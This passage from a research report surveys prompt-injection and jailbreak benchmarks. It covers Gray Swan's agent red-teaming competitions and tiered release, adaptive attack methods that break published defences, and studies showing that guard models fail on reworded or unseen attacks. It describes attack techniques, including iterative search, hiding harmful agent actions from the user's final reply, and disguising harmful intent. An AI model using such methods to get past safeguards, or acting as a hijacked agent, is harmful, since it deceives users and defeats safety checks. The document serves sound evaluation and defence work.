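BenchRisk is closely connected to MLCommons, which describes it as independent. McGregor and colleagues say that an early MLCommons safety benchmark inspired BenchRisk and that they developed the first two versions of their list within MLCommons working groups. At least four BenchRisk authors (Sean McGregor, Heather Frase, Alicia Parrish and Chris Knotz) also co-wrote the AILuminate paper with Ghosh and colleagues. MLCommons' *AI Risk & Reliability* page names McGregor as a leader of its work on AI agents.

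McGregor and colleagues disclose the overlap by marking AILuminate and two other benchmarks in their results. They also warn that their list may be subtly biased toward the risks AILuminate's developers had thought about and the precautions they took. AILuminate was the second benchmark they examined, and its developers were working to solve the same problems that went on the list. AILuminate's score of 75 is therefore best read as a well-documented self-assessment.

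McGregor and colleagues recommend confidentiality for benchmarks that people use to make practical decisions, such as whether a model is safe enough to deploy. They do not think every benchmark should be private, and accept that researchers make faster progress with a test they can download. Under this view, the same organisation could reasonably publish one set of attacks for research and keep another private for certification.

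#### How a test can wear out while it is still secret

The private version of ARC-AGI also shows that a test can lose value without anyone seeing its questions. Over four years of competitions, entrants ran about 10,000 evaluations on it, and its organisers came to suspect that the entries had overfitted to the hidden puzzles.

Suppose a team makes a small random change to its system, submits both versions, and keeps the change only if the score rises. Some changes will raise the score because they improve the system, and others because they happen to suit a few of the hidden puzzles. After hundreds of rounds, the system has collected many of these lucky changes. The team has never seen a puzzle, but it has learned from the scores which changes suit this particular set.

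For an attack benchmark, this means the maintainer should limit how often a developer can test and avoid reporting results in needless detail. Both restrictions make the test less useful to developers who want to fix their systems. A practice set reduces this problem because developers can run it as often as they like, while the maintainer saves the official set for occasional use.

### Gray Swan's competitions and tiered release

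Another approach is tiered release, in which the public, AI companies and government institutes each receive different parts of a benchmark. Gray Swan, a company that sells security testing and monitoring for AI systems, has developed two benchmarks of this kind from public competitions. It pays participants to attack AI agents, then selects some of the successful attacks for the benchmarks.

#### Agent Red Teaming

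The first was the Agent Red Teaming (ART) benchmark, which came out of a competition in March and April 2025. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes both. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) sponsored the competition with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to break 22 models in 44 scenarios, competing for $171,800 in prizes.

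In each scenario, participants tried to make an agent with simulated tools break one of its rules. One agent, for example, handled the records of 100 patients and was supposed to discuss only the current user's. Participants could talk to the agent directly or place instructions in material it would read. An AI judge made the first decision on each entry, and experts at the government institutes could review appeals.

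Over 62,000 attempts succeeded, about 3.4% of the total. The paper's main success rates are higher because they are per user session instead of per attempt. They average 5.7% for direct attacks and 27.1% for indirect prompt injections. Every model broke every type of rule at least once.

To make the benchmark, Gray Swan filtered the successful attacks with a stricter judge and took up to five for each combination of model and scenario. This produced 4,700 attacks, close to the maximum of 4,840 for 22 models and 44 scenarios. Gray Swan then ran the benchmark on 19 models. The models broke their rules in 20% to 60% of scenarios with one attack per scenario, and most broke them in nearly all scenarios with ten.

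The paper does not make clear how much of ART Gray Swan intended to publish. The abstract mentions releasing the benchmark, which could suggest that all 4,700 attacks would be public. The introduction describes a plan to release "the test cases" alongside a private leaderboard, to prevent overfitting and misuse. It does not define test cases, which could mean the scenarios with or without their attacks. A later passage mentions only the private leaderboard, with regular updates from future competitions. The paper includes five sample scenarios, with the agents' instructions and tools, and shortened examples of a few attacks.

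The text therefore supports reading ART as a partly private benchmark, despite the abstract. The updates may not have happened as planned. Dziemian and colleagues, many of them also at Gray Swan, list ART as having no updates in their 2026 comparison of agent benchmarks.

#### The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena

Gray Swan described the release much more clearly for its next benchmark, which is based on the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, the competition that produced the earlier deadline-email example. Its 464 participants made roughly 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Of the 41 scenarios, 18 involved agents with tools such as email or shopping, 15 involved coding agents and 8 involved agents that operate a computer through its screen. In 32 scenarios, an attack had to make the agent do something harmful and also keep this out of its final reply to the user.

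Attacks succeeded against all 13 models, with success rates per attempt ranging from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants still broke Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the main results. They also kept finding successful attacks at a roughly constant rate.

These rates don't measure how often real attacks succeed. Participants could see the agent's conversation so far and knew which action to aim for, whereas a real attacker would often have to guess. Gray Swan also asked companies to switch off any separate filters that normally protect their models.

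Dziemian and colleagues sampled up to nine successful attacks for each model and scenario, which gave a benchmark of 2,679 attacks. The table shows what each group receives.

| Recipient | Scenarios, judges and test software | Attacks |
|---|---|---|
| The public | Yes | 95 successful attacks on one open-weight model |
| AI companies that took part | Yes | All attacks on their own models and on open-weight models |
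| UK AISI and its US counterpart, CAISI | Yes | All attacks from the competition |

An open-weight model is one that anyone can download and run. Researchers outside these groups can also ask Gray Swan for an evaluation on the full benchmark, and they receive the result but not the attacks.

The 95 public attacks make up about 3.5% of the benchmark. All of them worked on Qwen3 VL 235B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, and none worked on any of the closed models. Dziemian (2026), in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*, considers them safe to publish for this reason. The same results also make them an unusually weak sample of the benchmark's attacks.

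#### What each group can do with its share

With the public test software, a researcher can write new attacks and test them on any model with the same 41 scenarios and judges. This preserves some of the openness that supporters of full publication want. The researcher can also check whether the scenarios are realistic and whether the judges make mistakes, but cannot repeat the published results without the private attacks.

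Publishing the scenarios has a drawback too, because a developer can train an agent to behave well in those 41 situations without seeing any of the withheld attacks. Scores could then improve more than security does. Dziemian and colleagues plan to counter this by writing new scenarios for each future competition.

Each AI company receives attacks on its own models so that it can train the models to resist them. This resembles coordinated disclosure, the practice of telling a system's maker about a flaw before telling the public. The training also mostly improves the models. If Anthropic trains Claude to resist a few hundred attacks that worked on it, Claude's users benefit.

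But those attacks are then no longer a fair test of that company's models. For each company, the held-out attacks are the ones on its competitors' closed models. This works less well if the held-out attacks resemble those the company has seen. Dziemian and colleagues found 63 nearly identical successful attacks built from one template, and together these worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. A company that has trained on a few of them has in effect seen the rest. Attacks also often transfer between models. A stricter arrangement would withhold whole families of similar attacks from every company.

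UK AISI and CAISI can run the full benchmark without involving Gray Swan. They could in principle confirm a company's score, or report that a defence works on the attacks its developer has seen but fails on the others. Even they should still not expect identical results. Gray Swan could run each attempt only once, and when Dziemian and colleagues repeated successful attacks on the same models, many failed the second time. An outsider who receives only a score therefore needs to know how many times each attack was run, and that number can be published without revealing the attacks.

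Dziemian and colleagues hope to update the benchmark every quarter with new scenarios and the latest models, so the cost of fresh attacks matters. Prize money came to about $37 per selected attack for ART and about $15 for the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, which had a $40,000 prize pool. Staff and computing costs are extra, and maintainers who depend on AI companies to help pay them take on a conflict of interest.

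## The case that no fixed set of attacks is enough

Keeping attacks private stops developers from tuning a defence to them, but it doesn't test the defence against an attacker who adapts. Suppose a company adds a new filter to its email assistant and tests it on a private suite from last year. The attacks were written before the filter existed, so none were designed to get past it. A real attacker would try something, see it fail and try something else.

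Some security researchers therefore care less about whether the attacks are public than about whether the test is adaptive. In an adaptive test, each attack xₜ depends on what happened to the earlier ones:

xₜ = A(x₁, r₁, …, xₜ₋₁, rₜ₋₁)

Here A is the attacker, either a person or a program, and r₁ to rₜ₋₁ are the system's responses so far. The measured success rate therefore depends on the attacker's skill and the number of attempts as well as on the defence.

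Researchers in image recognition had the same problem years earlier. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) recounts that many defences against doctored images held up against fixed attacks but failed once someone adapted the attacks to them. In a later study, researchers broke thirteen defences whose developers had already run adaptive tests, so a developer's own attempt to break a defence may not be good enough.

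Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) gave an early warning about prompt injection defences in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*. They broke eight defences, mainly filters and changes to the prompt, with four variants of an automatic attack that uses a model's internal calculations to improve an attack string. Ma and colleagues point out that this method needs the model's weights, so testers cannot use it on closed commercial models.

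### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports a broader test, in which researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere attacked twelve recent defences of four kinds. Some change the prompt, for example by repeating the user's request after the untrusted text. Some train the model on known attacks, and others screen its inputs with a guard model. The rest rely on keeping something secret from the attacker, such as a hidden check that the model has to pass.

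All of Nasr and colleagues' attack methods repeat the same loop of proposing attacks, scoring the results, and revising the most promising ones. The search method uses one language model to write new attacks and another to comment on each result and score it from 1 to 10, with up to 800 queries per scenario. A second method trains the attacking model on the results, and a third uses the target's internal calculations. The researchers also held a competition with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

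Most of the defences' developers had reported attack success rates near zero, but Nasr and colleagues achieved rates above 90% against most of the defences. Their attacks succeeded 96% of the time against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, compared with 2% for AgentDojo's static attacks. Circuit Breakers, a training method against jailbreaks, failed on every HarmBench request. The guard model PIGuard did better, but attacks still succeeded 71% of the time.

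The results for OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini show most clearly what a static test can miss. AgentDojo's standard attack never worked on this model, with no defence or with any of seven added defences, so a static test would have rated all eight versions as equally safe. But the search succeeded in 75% of cases with no defence, 75% with a filter called PromptGuard, and 47% with Spotlighting, which adds markers to separate trusted text from untrusted text. Spotlighting seems to have helped, but PromptGuard doesn't.

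Nasr and colleagues compared people with the search on 29 scenarios that both had attempted. The search broke 69% of them within 800 queries. People broke 100%, but this counts a scenario as broken if any participant succeeded, and many people usually tried each one, while the search ran only once. Three participants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them broke 75%, and the other two did worse than the search. Some human successes must also have been very rare, because the success rate per submission against GPT-5 behind one commercial filter was 0.0% to one decimal place, which means people got through less than once in 2,000 tries, if at all.

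Attackers did not always need to know how a defence worked. MELON relies on a hidden prompt, but on one open model the search broke it in 76% of cases without any information about the defence and in 95% with full knowledge of it. Keeping the design secret helped a little, but not nearly enough to make the system safe.

### Learning from the target and trying again

Part of the increase measured in such studies may come from repeated attempts. AgentDojo's standard attack is a single template, whereas the search can make hundreds of attempts and needs only one success. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (January 2025), from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has results on both new attacks and repeated attempts. Its target was an agent running on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in October 2024.

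CAISI worked with attackers from UK AISI to develop new attacks on a random subset of the user tasks in AgentDojo's simulated office, then ran them on held-out tasks. The strongest existing attack had succeeded 11% of the time, and the strongest new one succeeded 81% of the time. Attackers can overfit by writing attacks that work only on the tasks they practised on, but these attacks worked on the held-out tasks and also in AgentDojo's travel, Slack and banking environments.

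CAISI's attacks were also a fixed list by the time of the final test. They did well because CAISI had developed them against this model, and they might do much worse against its successors. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was far more resistant to older attacks than its predecessor. An adaptive attack therefore becomes a static one as soon as somebody releases a new model or defence.

CAISI then measured the effect of repetition separately by attempting five harmful tasks 25 times each, and the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, 25 attempts would make success almost certain, so the chance must have varied widely between tasks. Because repetition alone can raise the success rate, a fair comparison between static and adaptive attacks should give both the same number of attempts.

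### Why a near-zero score can be cheap

The attacks of Nasr and colleagues are expensive, and some need people. Ma and colleagues wanted an adaptive test that anyone could rerun. Their system, AutoDojo, starts with existing attacks and ranks them by how often they work. A language model studies the ranking, guesses why some attacks did better than others, and writes a new one. After six rounds AutoDojo returns the best new attack. It scores an attack x by

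S(x) = Σ 1[the agent carries out the attacker's goal in case c after reading x]

where the sum runs over several user requests c that lead the agent to read the same material. One attack therefore has to work on many requests, since a real attacker would rarely know what the user is going to ask. The model that writes the attacks sees how often each one succeeded but does not know which defence it faces.

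Ma and colleagues tested ten defences on five models, using 389 pairs of user task and attacker goal from AgentDojo. The table shows some of the results. The last column shows the share of ordinary tasks that GPT-4o-mini completed without an attack.

| Defence | GPT-4o-mini: static ASR | GPT-4o-mini: generated ASR | Claude Haiku 4.5: static ASR | Claude Haiku 4.5: generated ASR | Ordinary tasks completed (GPT-4o-mini) |
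|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.6% | 52.4% | 0.3% | 1.8% | 66.7% |
| DataFilter | 12.6% | 33.4% | 0.0% | 1.5% | 64.9% |
| ProtectAI | 7.2% | 15.4% | 2.8% | 1.3% | 47.4% |
| PIGuard | 0.0% | 28.0% | 0.0% | 0.8% | 43.9% |
| Progent | 8.2% | 7.7% | 0.0% | 0.5% | 63.2% |
| CaMeL | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0.5% | 26.3% |

On Claude Haiku 4.5 with no added defence, the static attack succeeded in one of 389 cases (0.3%). A developer who installed PIGuard on this model could truthfully report a success rate of zero, but the filter would have stopped only one attack, because the model already resisted the rest. Any defence would look good in this test, even one that did nothing and left the success rate at 0.3%.

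A filter can also achieve a low attack success rate by recognising the wording of the standard attack. PIGuard stopped that attack completely on GPT-4o-mini, yet 28.0% of the newly generated attacks succeeded. Filters can also block attacks by deleting a lot of harmless text along with them. With PIGuard installed, GPT-4o-mini completed 43.9% of its ordinary tasks, down from 66.7% without it. A filter that deleted every incoming message would stop every injection, so an attack success rate means little without a measure of how useful the agent still is.

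#### Where the generated attacks did worse

AutoDojo's attacks were sometimes weaker than the static one. With no defence, they succeeded 52.4% of the time on GPT-4o-mini, compared with 58.6% for the static attack, and 34.7% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared with 50.4%. Ma and colleagues give two reasons. A blunt attack works well when nothing is filtering it, and subtlety adds little. They also made AutoDojo return a new attack every time, even when one of its starting attacks had done better, to measure what the generation step added.

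A real attacker would use whichever attack worked best, so the real risk is at least as high as the larger of the two figures, and a tester should always run the old attacks alongside the new ones. The same experiment also shows that an attack called "adaptive" can be weaker than a static one. Ma and colleagues ran four earlier adaptive methods on the undefended GPT-4o-mini with the same limited number of attempts as AutoDojo. The best of them succeeded 23.1% of the time, less than half as often as the static attack. The methods' inventors had allowed more attempts, but the model would have looked safer to a developer who ran only these limited versions than to one who ran the old static attack.

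### Live attackers on held-out scenarios

CAISI and AutoDojo both used new attacks but relied largely on AgentDojo's public scenarios, which developers can train on. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) combined new attacks with held-out scenarios. Its benchmark has 10 scenarios for practice and 21 others for the evaluation. In one of these, a model decides whether to accept a conference paper, and the attacker controls the authors' reply to the reviewers.

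The benchmark includes no attack strings. A language model writes each attack during the test and receives its earlier attempts, the responses and some feedback from the judge. It has up to 15 rounds to succeed. The defending model has no record of earlier rounds, as if the attacker had opened a new session each time. Jain and colleagues tested three models in each of the two roles: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. They ran five battles for each scenario and pair of models, 945 in all.

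After one round, the attackers had succeeded in 0% of battles against Opus and GPT-5.4, and in 1.0% against Gemini. By round 15 the rates were 7.9%, 9.5% and 16.8%, and still rising. These figures exaggerate the difference between early and late rounds a little, because Jain and colleagues had revised the scenarios partly so that attacks would succeed over several rounds. A replayed attack from a tested list might also do better than a first live attempt.

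They ran a smaller experiment to test whether the attackers were learning or merely trying again. On three scenarios, attackers who could see their previous attempts and the responses won 13 of 36 battles. Attackers who could see neither won none of 36, with the same limit of 15 attempts. This is good evidence that the history mattered, but it does not show which part did, because an attacker who cannot see its own attempts may also keep repeating them.

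Jain and colleagues also saved the input sequences from 62 successful battles and replayed each one three times against each model. The sequences worked in 67.2% of trials against the model they had originally beaten and in 11.8% against the others. Sequences that had beaten GPT-5.4 worked on Gemini in 26 of 36 trials, but those that had beaten Gemini worked on GPT-5.4 in only 6 of 114. A fixed set of attacks collected on one model can therefore make another model look much safer than it would against a live attacker.

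#### Small samples

With five battles per combination, the results for single scenarios are very rough. An attacker that wins none of five could still have a true success rate as high as 43%. The difference between Opus and GPT-5.4 could easily be due to chance, and it also depends on the judge. When Jain and colleagues counted every appearance of protected text in the output, including inside refusals, Opus's rate rose to 15.2% and GPT-5.4's to 10.8%, which reversed their order.

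Jain and colleagues repeated the most striking results with 60 battles per model. In a scenario where a coding assistant holds another user's password, attackers got the password from Opus in 30 battles and from Gemini in 3. In the conference scenario, they succeeded against Gemini in 26 battles and against Opus in none. These differences are too large to be noise, although Jain and colleagues chose the scenarios because they had already seen a gap there. The models also had no tools in this test, so the judge assessed only their written responses.

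The 21 evaluation scenarios, the code and the records of the battles are now public, so anyone can check the work. But keeping the test fresh will now take new scenarios as well as live attackers.

### Cost, skill and comparability

Adaptive tests cost more than replaying a fixed list of attacks, and human attackers cost even more. The 945 battles took about 26,400 model calls, or about 28 per battle. Ma and colleagues ran their full evaluation only once because it was expensive, so they give no margins of error and ask readers to rely only on large differences.

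Finding a serious weakness may take much less effort than this. Nasr and colleagues' search usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries. When it broke an undefended Gemini 2.5 Pro, the median first success took 13 queries. AutoDojo reached 26.0% against PIGuard on GPT-4o-mini after two rounds, 28.0% after six and 30.8% after twelve. Nasr and colleagues advise academic researchers to spend some time attacking their own defences by hand, because a defence's designer often knows best where it is weak.

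The attacker's skill is harder to deal with. In the 945 battles, Opus won 16.8% of the time as an attacker, Gemini 12.1% and GPT-5.4 only 5.4%. Attacking models sometimes refuse to help, so a company could get a better score for its defence by choosing an attacker that refuses more often. Giving the attacker more information does not always make it more successful. When Ma and colleagues told their attacking model why each attempt had failed and showed it PIGuard's internal scores, its success rate fell from 28.0% to 23.4%. Its attacks got better at passing the filter but worse at steering the agent.

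Using several attackers reduces this problem. Jain and colleagues pooled the results of all three attackers and found 1.7 to 2.2 times as many distinct successful inputs against each defending model as the best attacker found alone, but pooling also tripled the number of battles.

These dependencies make results hard to compare between studies. Success rates for adaptive attacks on PIGuard range from 0.8% with Claude Haiku 4.5 in AutoDojo to 71% with Gemini 2.5 Pro in the tests by Nasr and colleagues. The models, the tasks, the number of attempts and what the attacker could see all differed. The search in Nasr and colleagues' tests could tailor an attack to each case and read the filter's confidence score, while in AutoDojo one attack had to work for several user requests. Nasr and colleagues warn that their numbers do not support a ranking of the twelve defences.

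Supporters of adaptive testing can reply that a benchmark may standardise the attacker instead of the attacks. AutoDojo uses the same attacking model and number of rounds against every defence, and Jain and colleagues do much the same. This allows fair comparisons within one study but works less well over time, because companies change and withdraw their models, and a better attacking model would succeed more often against every defence. Old defences would then need retesting, whereas a fixed list of attacks can stay the same for years.

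Researchers also disagree about which attacker matters. Nasr and colleagues assume one with ample computing power, because they want to know whether a defence can be broken at all. Ma and colleagues assume an attacker with fewer resources who sees only which attempts succeed. A company deciding whether to deploy an assistant probably needs to know how it holds up against both. A static test can add information about a third kind, since many attackers will just copy something they found online. Nasr and colleagues accept that filters are useful against these attackers.

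### When an adaptive attack fails

An adaptive attack can fail because the defence is strong or because the attacker is weak. Even 800 failed attempts do not show which is true, because the program that generated them may have kept repeating a poor approach. Nasr and colleagues therefore say that a test can never prove a defence robust, and can at most fail to break one after a serious effort.

This limit is more severe for static tests, whose attackers did not try to break the particular defence. But it means that adaptive testing cannot certify a system as safe, which a buyer or regulator might want. How convincing a low score is depends on the description of who attacked, how often, and with what knowledge.

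Confidence in some defences rests mainly on their design. In CaMeL, one model plans the agent's actions from the user's request alone. A second model reads untrusted material but cannot use tools, and fixed rules check where the information in each action came from. Attack tests of such a system mainly check its rules and programming. Nasr and colleagues left out defences of this kind because the attacks they used would inevitably have failed in most of the chosen scenarios, so their results do not show that every defence fails.

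In the AutoDojo tests, no more than 1.8% of either static or generated attacks got past CaMeL on any of the five models. But CaMeL greatly reduced usefulness, and GPT-4o-mini completed only 26.3% of its ordinary tasks with it installed. Ma and colleagues also report good results for ROPE, which tracks where information came from and reduces usefulness much less. Ma also led the development of ROPE, so an independent test would be more convincing.

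### What testers still have to publish or withhold

A maintainer who uses adaptive testing must still decide whether to publish the program that generates attacks, the attacks it has produced, or both. Ma and colleagues released both the program and a library of finished attacks. The library is a new static set, but if developers train on it, a tester can run the program again against the improved defence. Publishing the program therefore damages the test less than publishing a list of attacks does, although developers may still learn the style of attack the program tends to produce.

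Nasr and colleagues also ask developers to release the code of their defences and give outsiders an easy way to attack those defences, since human attackers found weaknesses that the automated search missed. They recommend that companies give human testers full details of the defences in place. Under this approach, outsiders need access to the system more than they need a list of attacks, and a company that keeps its defences closed can prevent the test.

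## Whether and how far public attack sets overstate the strength of defences

Adaptive attacks, which are tailored to a particular defence, have beaten many defences that did well in static tests, but those results do not show whether publishing the static tests made them too easy. To measure the effect of publication, a tester needs new attacks that nobody has tailored to the defence. If the defence stops most of the public attacks but few of the new ones, the public score probably overstated its strength, possibly for more than one reason.

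| Cause | How it improves the score | Does withholding the attacks help? |
|---|---|---|
| Contamination | The defence trained on the test items or close copies | Mostly |
| Tuning by repeated testing | The developer keeps every change that improves the score, including lucky ones | Only if the maintainer also limits testing |
| Items unlike real attacks | The test attacks are easier to spot than real ones | No |
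| Test recognition | The model notices that it is in a test and behaves more cautiously | No |

The boundaries are not always sharp. Angulo and colleagues count a test as contaminated even when every item is new, if the items follow a pattern common in the training data. For example, a guard model trained on thousands of role-play jailbreaks may block a new one because it follows the same pattern. This result is fair evidence for a claim that the guard stops role-play jailbreaks, but inflated evidence for a claim that it recognises harmful requests in general. They leave test recognition out of their classification because a model that recognises a test has not learned any of the answers.

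### Guard models on new prompts

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten guard models on 1,300 prompts from public datasets, including JailbreakBench, and on 145 new ones. Most of the new prompts present a harmful request as ordinary business or research. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest accuracy on the public prompts, at 91.0%, but classified only 33.8% of the new ones correctly.

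About 62% of the prompts in the public set are harmful, compared with 93% in the new one. Meta's LlamaGuard-3-8B passed 97.3% of harmless prompts and caught only 21.8% of harmful ones, so its accuracy would fall on any set with a smaller share of harmless prompts, whether or not it had seen the prompts before.

Young reports accuracy on harmful prompts only for the two sets combined. But the new set has just ten harmless prompts, so the totals limit each set's accuracy on harmful prompts to a narrow range, shown in the last two columns of the table.

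| Guard model | All prompts, public | All prompts, new | Harmful prompts only, public | Harmful prompts only, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 82–83% | 43–50% |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 57.5% | 29.7% | 32–34% | 24–32% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |

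On harmful prompts alone, Qwen3Guard still falls by more than 50 points, but LlamaGuard-3-8B's reported fall of 26 points disappears because it caught a similarly low share of harmful prompts in both sets.

The mix of prompts also inflates the scores of guard models that flag too much. A model that flagged every prompt would have scored 93% on the new set. Young suggests that Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B and LlamaGuard-3-1B, whose scores fell least, may be better choices against new attacks. But each wrongly flagged about a third of the harmless prompts, far more than the other eight models did.

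Young raises the possibility that contamination explains Qwen3Guard's result, but acknowledges that the data cannot prove it. The new prompts are also much less explicit than the public ones, and some may not deserve a refusal. For example, a security trainer might well ask which security mechanisms protect against social engineering (tricking people into giving away access), but Young presents this question as an attack. The people who labelled the new prompts agreed closely, but they could share an unusually strict view of what counts as harmful.

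Some evidence suggests that guard models do not simply memorise public attacks. The ten guard models had an average error rate of 56.9% on a public collection of real jailbreaks from 2022 and 2023, compared with 8.9% to 27.8% across the categories of JailbreakBench. Most of the models had evidently not learned to block these jailbreaks, although anyone could have trained on them.

### Learning to recognise the dataset

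Young could not see what the guard models had been trained on. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, avoided this problem by training new detectors on 18 public datasets with about 105,000 prompts in total, 47% of them malicious. The detectors are simple classifiers that take a language model's internal activity as input while it processes a prompt.

Fomin measured the detectors by AUC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen attack a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless prompt. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. In the usual kind of test, Fomin divided the prompts into five parts, trained a detector on four and tested it on the fifth, repeating this for each part. The test prompts were new to the detector but came from the same datasets as its training prompts. A detector that reads Llama 3.1 8B had an AUC of 0.996 in this test.

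Fomin then held out one whole dataset at a time, and the AUC fell to 0.912, which means the detector put 8.8% of pairs in the wrong order, up from 0.4%. With three other language models, the AUC fell by between 0.080 and 0.165.

A likely explanation is that the detectors learned to recognise datasets. Six of the datasets contain only attacks and five contain only harmless text, such as emails from the company Enron. A detector that learns to recognise Enron emails can classify them all as harmless without learning anything about attacks. Fomin trained a separate classifier to identify the dataset a prompt came from, and its accuracy was as high as 96.6%.

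The gap does not prove that the detector relies on shortcuts, because holding out a dataset may also remove the only examples of a certain kind of attack, which would itself make the detector worse. When Fomin disabled 14 features that seemed to depend on particular datasets, the AUC changed by only 0.1 points, so Fomin does not claim that these shortcuts cause the gap. Accuracy also fell by an average of 12.5 points on five datasets that mix attacks with harmless prompts, so the fall was not limited to datasets that contain only one or the other.

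Fomin's result should concern maintainers who publish half of a dataset and keep the other half private. A developer can train a defence on the public half and score almost perfectly on the private half without seeing it. Testing on the private half would expose a defence that had memorised individual prompts, but not one that had learned the habits of the people who wrote them.

### When the new test measures something else

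A more dramatic fall appears in Neves, Cruz Filho and colleagues (2026), in *GuardNet*. They tested a detector from the company ProtectAI on 50 prompts of their own and on 200 from JailbreakBench. They measured performance by the F1 score, which combines missed attacks with false alarms:

F1 = 2 × caught / (2 × caught + missed + false alarms)

The detector scored 1.000 on the 50 prompts and 0.000 on the other 200. Neves and colleagues conclude that it had memorised public attacks and could not detect unseen ones.

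The two sets test different things, though. The 50 prompts include jailbreaks and prompt injections, which ProtectAI's detector is meant to find. The JailbreakBench prompts are 100 plain harmful requests and 100 harmless ones. A plain request for something dangerous contains no injected instruction, so an injection detector has nothing to detect. Fomin tested what appears to be the same detector on other public datasets, including AdvBench and HarmBench, and it caught none of the harmful requests there either. It also caught only 8% of indirect prompt injections, which is a serious weakness, but the JailbreakBench result is little evidence for or against memorisation.

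The detector did perfectly on the private set and failed on the public one, which is also odd if contamination explains the difference. Neves and colleagues reply that the language model that wrote their 50 prompts may have copied attacks from public sources. That is possible, but they did not compare the prompts with the detector's training data.

The zero must come from a fixed threshold (the score above which the detector flags a prompt) or a narrow range of thresholds, although Neves and colleagues describe it as the highest F1 they found while varying the threshold. If the threshold were low enough to flag all 200 prompts, the detector would catch all 100 harmful ones and raise 100 false alarms, giving an F1 of 0.667. GuardNet, their own detector, scored 0.714 on this set, only slightly better than flagging everything.

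### Requests that are too easy to refuse

Public attack sets may also be easy for reasons unrelated to anyone having seen them. Golchin and Wetter (2026), in *Intent Laundering*, argue that AdvBench is repetitive and unrealistically blunt. They measured how similar its 520 requests are in meaning, on a scale where 1 is identical. More than 45% had a similarity of 0.95 or higher to another request in the set. At a threshold of 0.85, only about 11% were unique, compared with nearly 94% of an equally large sample of school mathematics problems. Keeping one request from each group of near-duplicates, at a threshold of 0.9, left 207 of the 520.

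Duplicates give extra weight to some requests, which raises the score of a defence that handles those requests well, but they do not by themselves make scores too high or too low. They also make a result look more certain than it is. If near-duplicates always succeed or fail together, the true margin of error is at least 1.6 times as wide as the one for 520 separate requests.

Golchin and Wetter then had a language model rewrite the 207 requests to remove overtly alarming wording. The mean attack success rate across ten models rose from 3.86% to 87.54%. It rose from 10.55% to 79.10% on 200 requests from HarmBench, and from 3.54% to 88.06% on 288 from StrongREJECT, which they had not used to develop the method. These figures are for the first rewriting, before the rewriting model received any feedback from the models under attack.

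Such a large rise is convincing only if the new requests ask for the same harmful things. To check this, Golchin and Wetter had a model describe the harm at stake in each original request, and a judge compared each reply with that description. The judge had to rate a reply as safer if the rewriting had lost the original intent, and also had to assess whether the reply would be of practical use. The researchers also compared the judge's ratings with human ratings.

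However, GPT-5.1 both rewrote the requests and judged the replies, so it could misread a rewritten request the same way both times. In a stronger test, people who had never seen the originals would say what each new request was for. The rewriting also changed more than individual words, so it is hard to tell how much of the rise comes from the wording alone.

Even if the rewriting fully preserved the requests' intent, the comparison is between plain requests and disguised ones. Golchin and Wetter present the rewriting as a jailbreak technique, and jailbreaks are meant to work better than plain requests. Their result shows that a model's refusal of blunt requests is poor evidence of how it handles subtle ones. It does not show that any model had memorised AdvBench, and a private set of equally blunt requests would be just as misleading.

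Golchin and Wetter also say that real attackers rarely use such obvious language, but they do not compare the datasets with records of real attacks. Le, Goh and Tang (2026), who work for GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, come a little closer to real use in *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models*. They find public sets too easy because the attacks repeat old templates that many guard models already recognise, and because the harmless prompts are so simple that a filter can do well by flagging a few suspicious words. They also criticise attacks from public competitions, because participants write them to solve a puzzle rather than to steal anything.

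Their own private set has 770 harmless prompts from Singapore's public service chatbots and 159 attacks. They deliberately included harmless prompts that sound like attacks, such as ones that give the chatbot forceful instructions. An automated system wrote the attacks against the chatbots, so nobody had adapted them to the guard models under test.

Meta's PromptGuard had an F1 of only 0.23. Its precision and recall imply that it caught 25 of the 159 attacks and flagged 37 of the 770 harmless prompts. A detector that Le and colleagues designed using a small general-purpose model from Google reached 0.84, but they wrote its instructions and also chose the test, and outsiders cannot inspect the prompts. Only the harmless prompts are real, so the test cannot measure how often PromptGuard would stop an actual attacker.

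### Overfitting without contamination

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) demonstrated this kind of overfitting in *The reusable holdout*, using data with random labels, which no classifier can predict more than half the time. They simulated an analyst who repeatedly checks the same held-out data when choosing variables. The resulting classifier was right about 63% of the time on the held-out data, but only about half the time on fresh data.

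The same thing can happen when many people use one attack benchmark. Suppose 50 developers each test a defence on 100 attacks, and every defence has a true attack success rate of 20%. As with Meta's many versions of Llama 4, the best result will owe something to luck. If the errors are independent, the standard error of each result is

√(0.2 × 0.8 / 100) = 4 percentage points

The lowest of 50 such results is on average about 2.25 standard errors below the true value:

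20% − 2.25 × 4% = 11%

The winner will therefore appear to let through about 11% of attacks but will probably let through about 20% of a new set, even though nobody has trained on the test or cheated. A reader who sees only the winning result will think the defence is nearly twice as good as it is.

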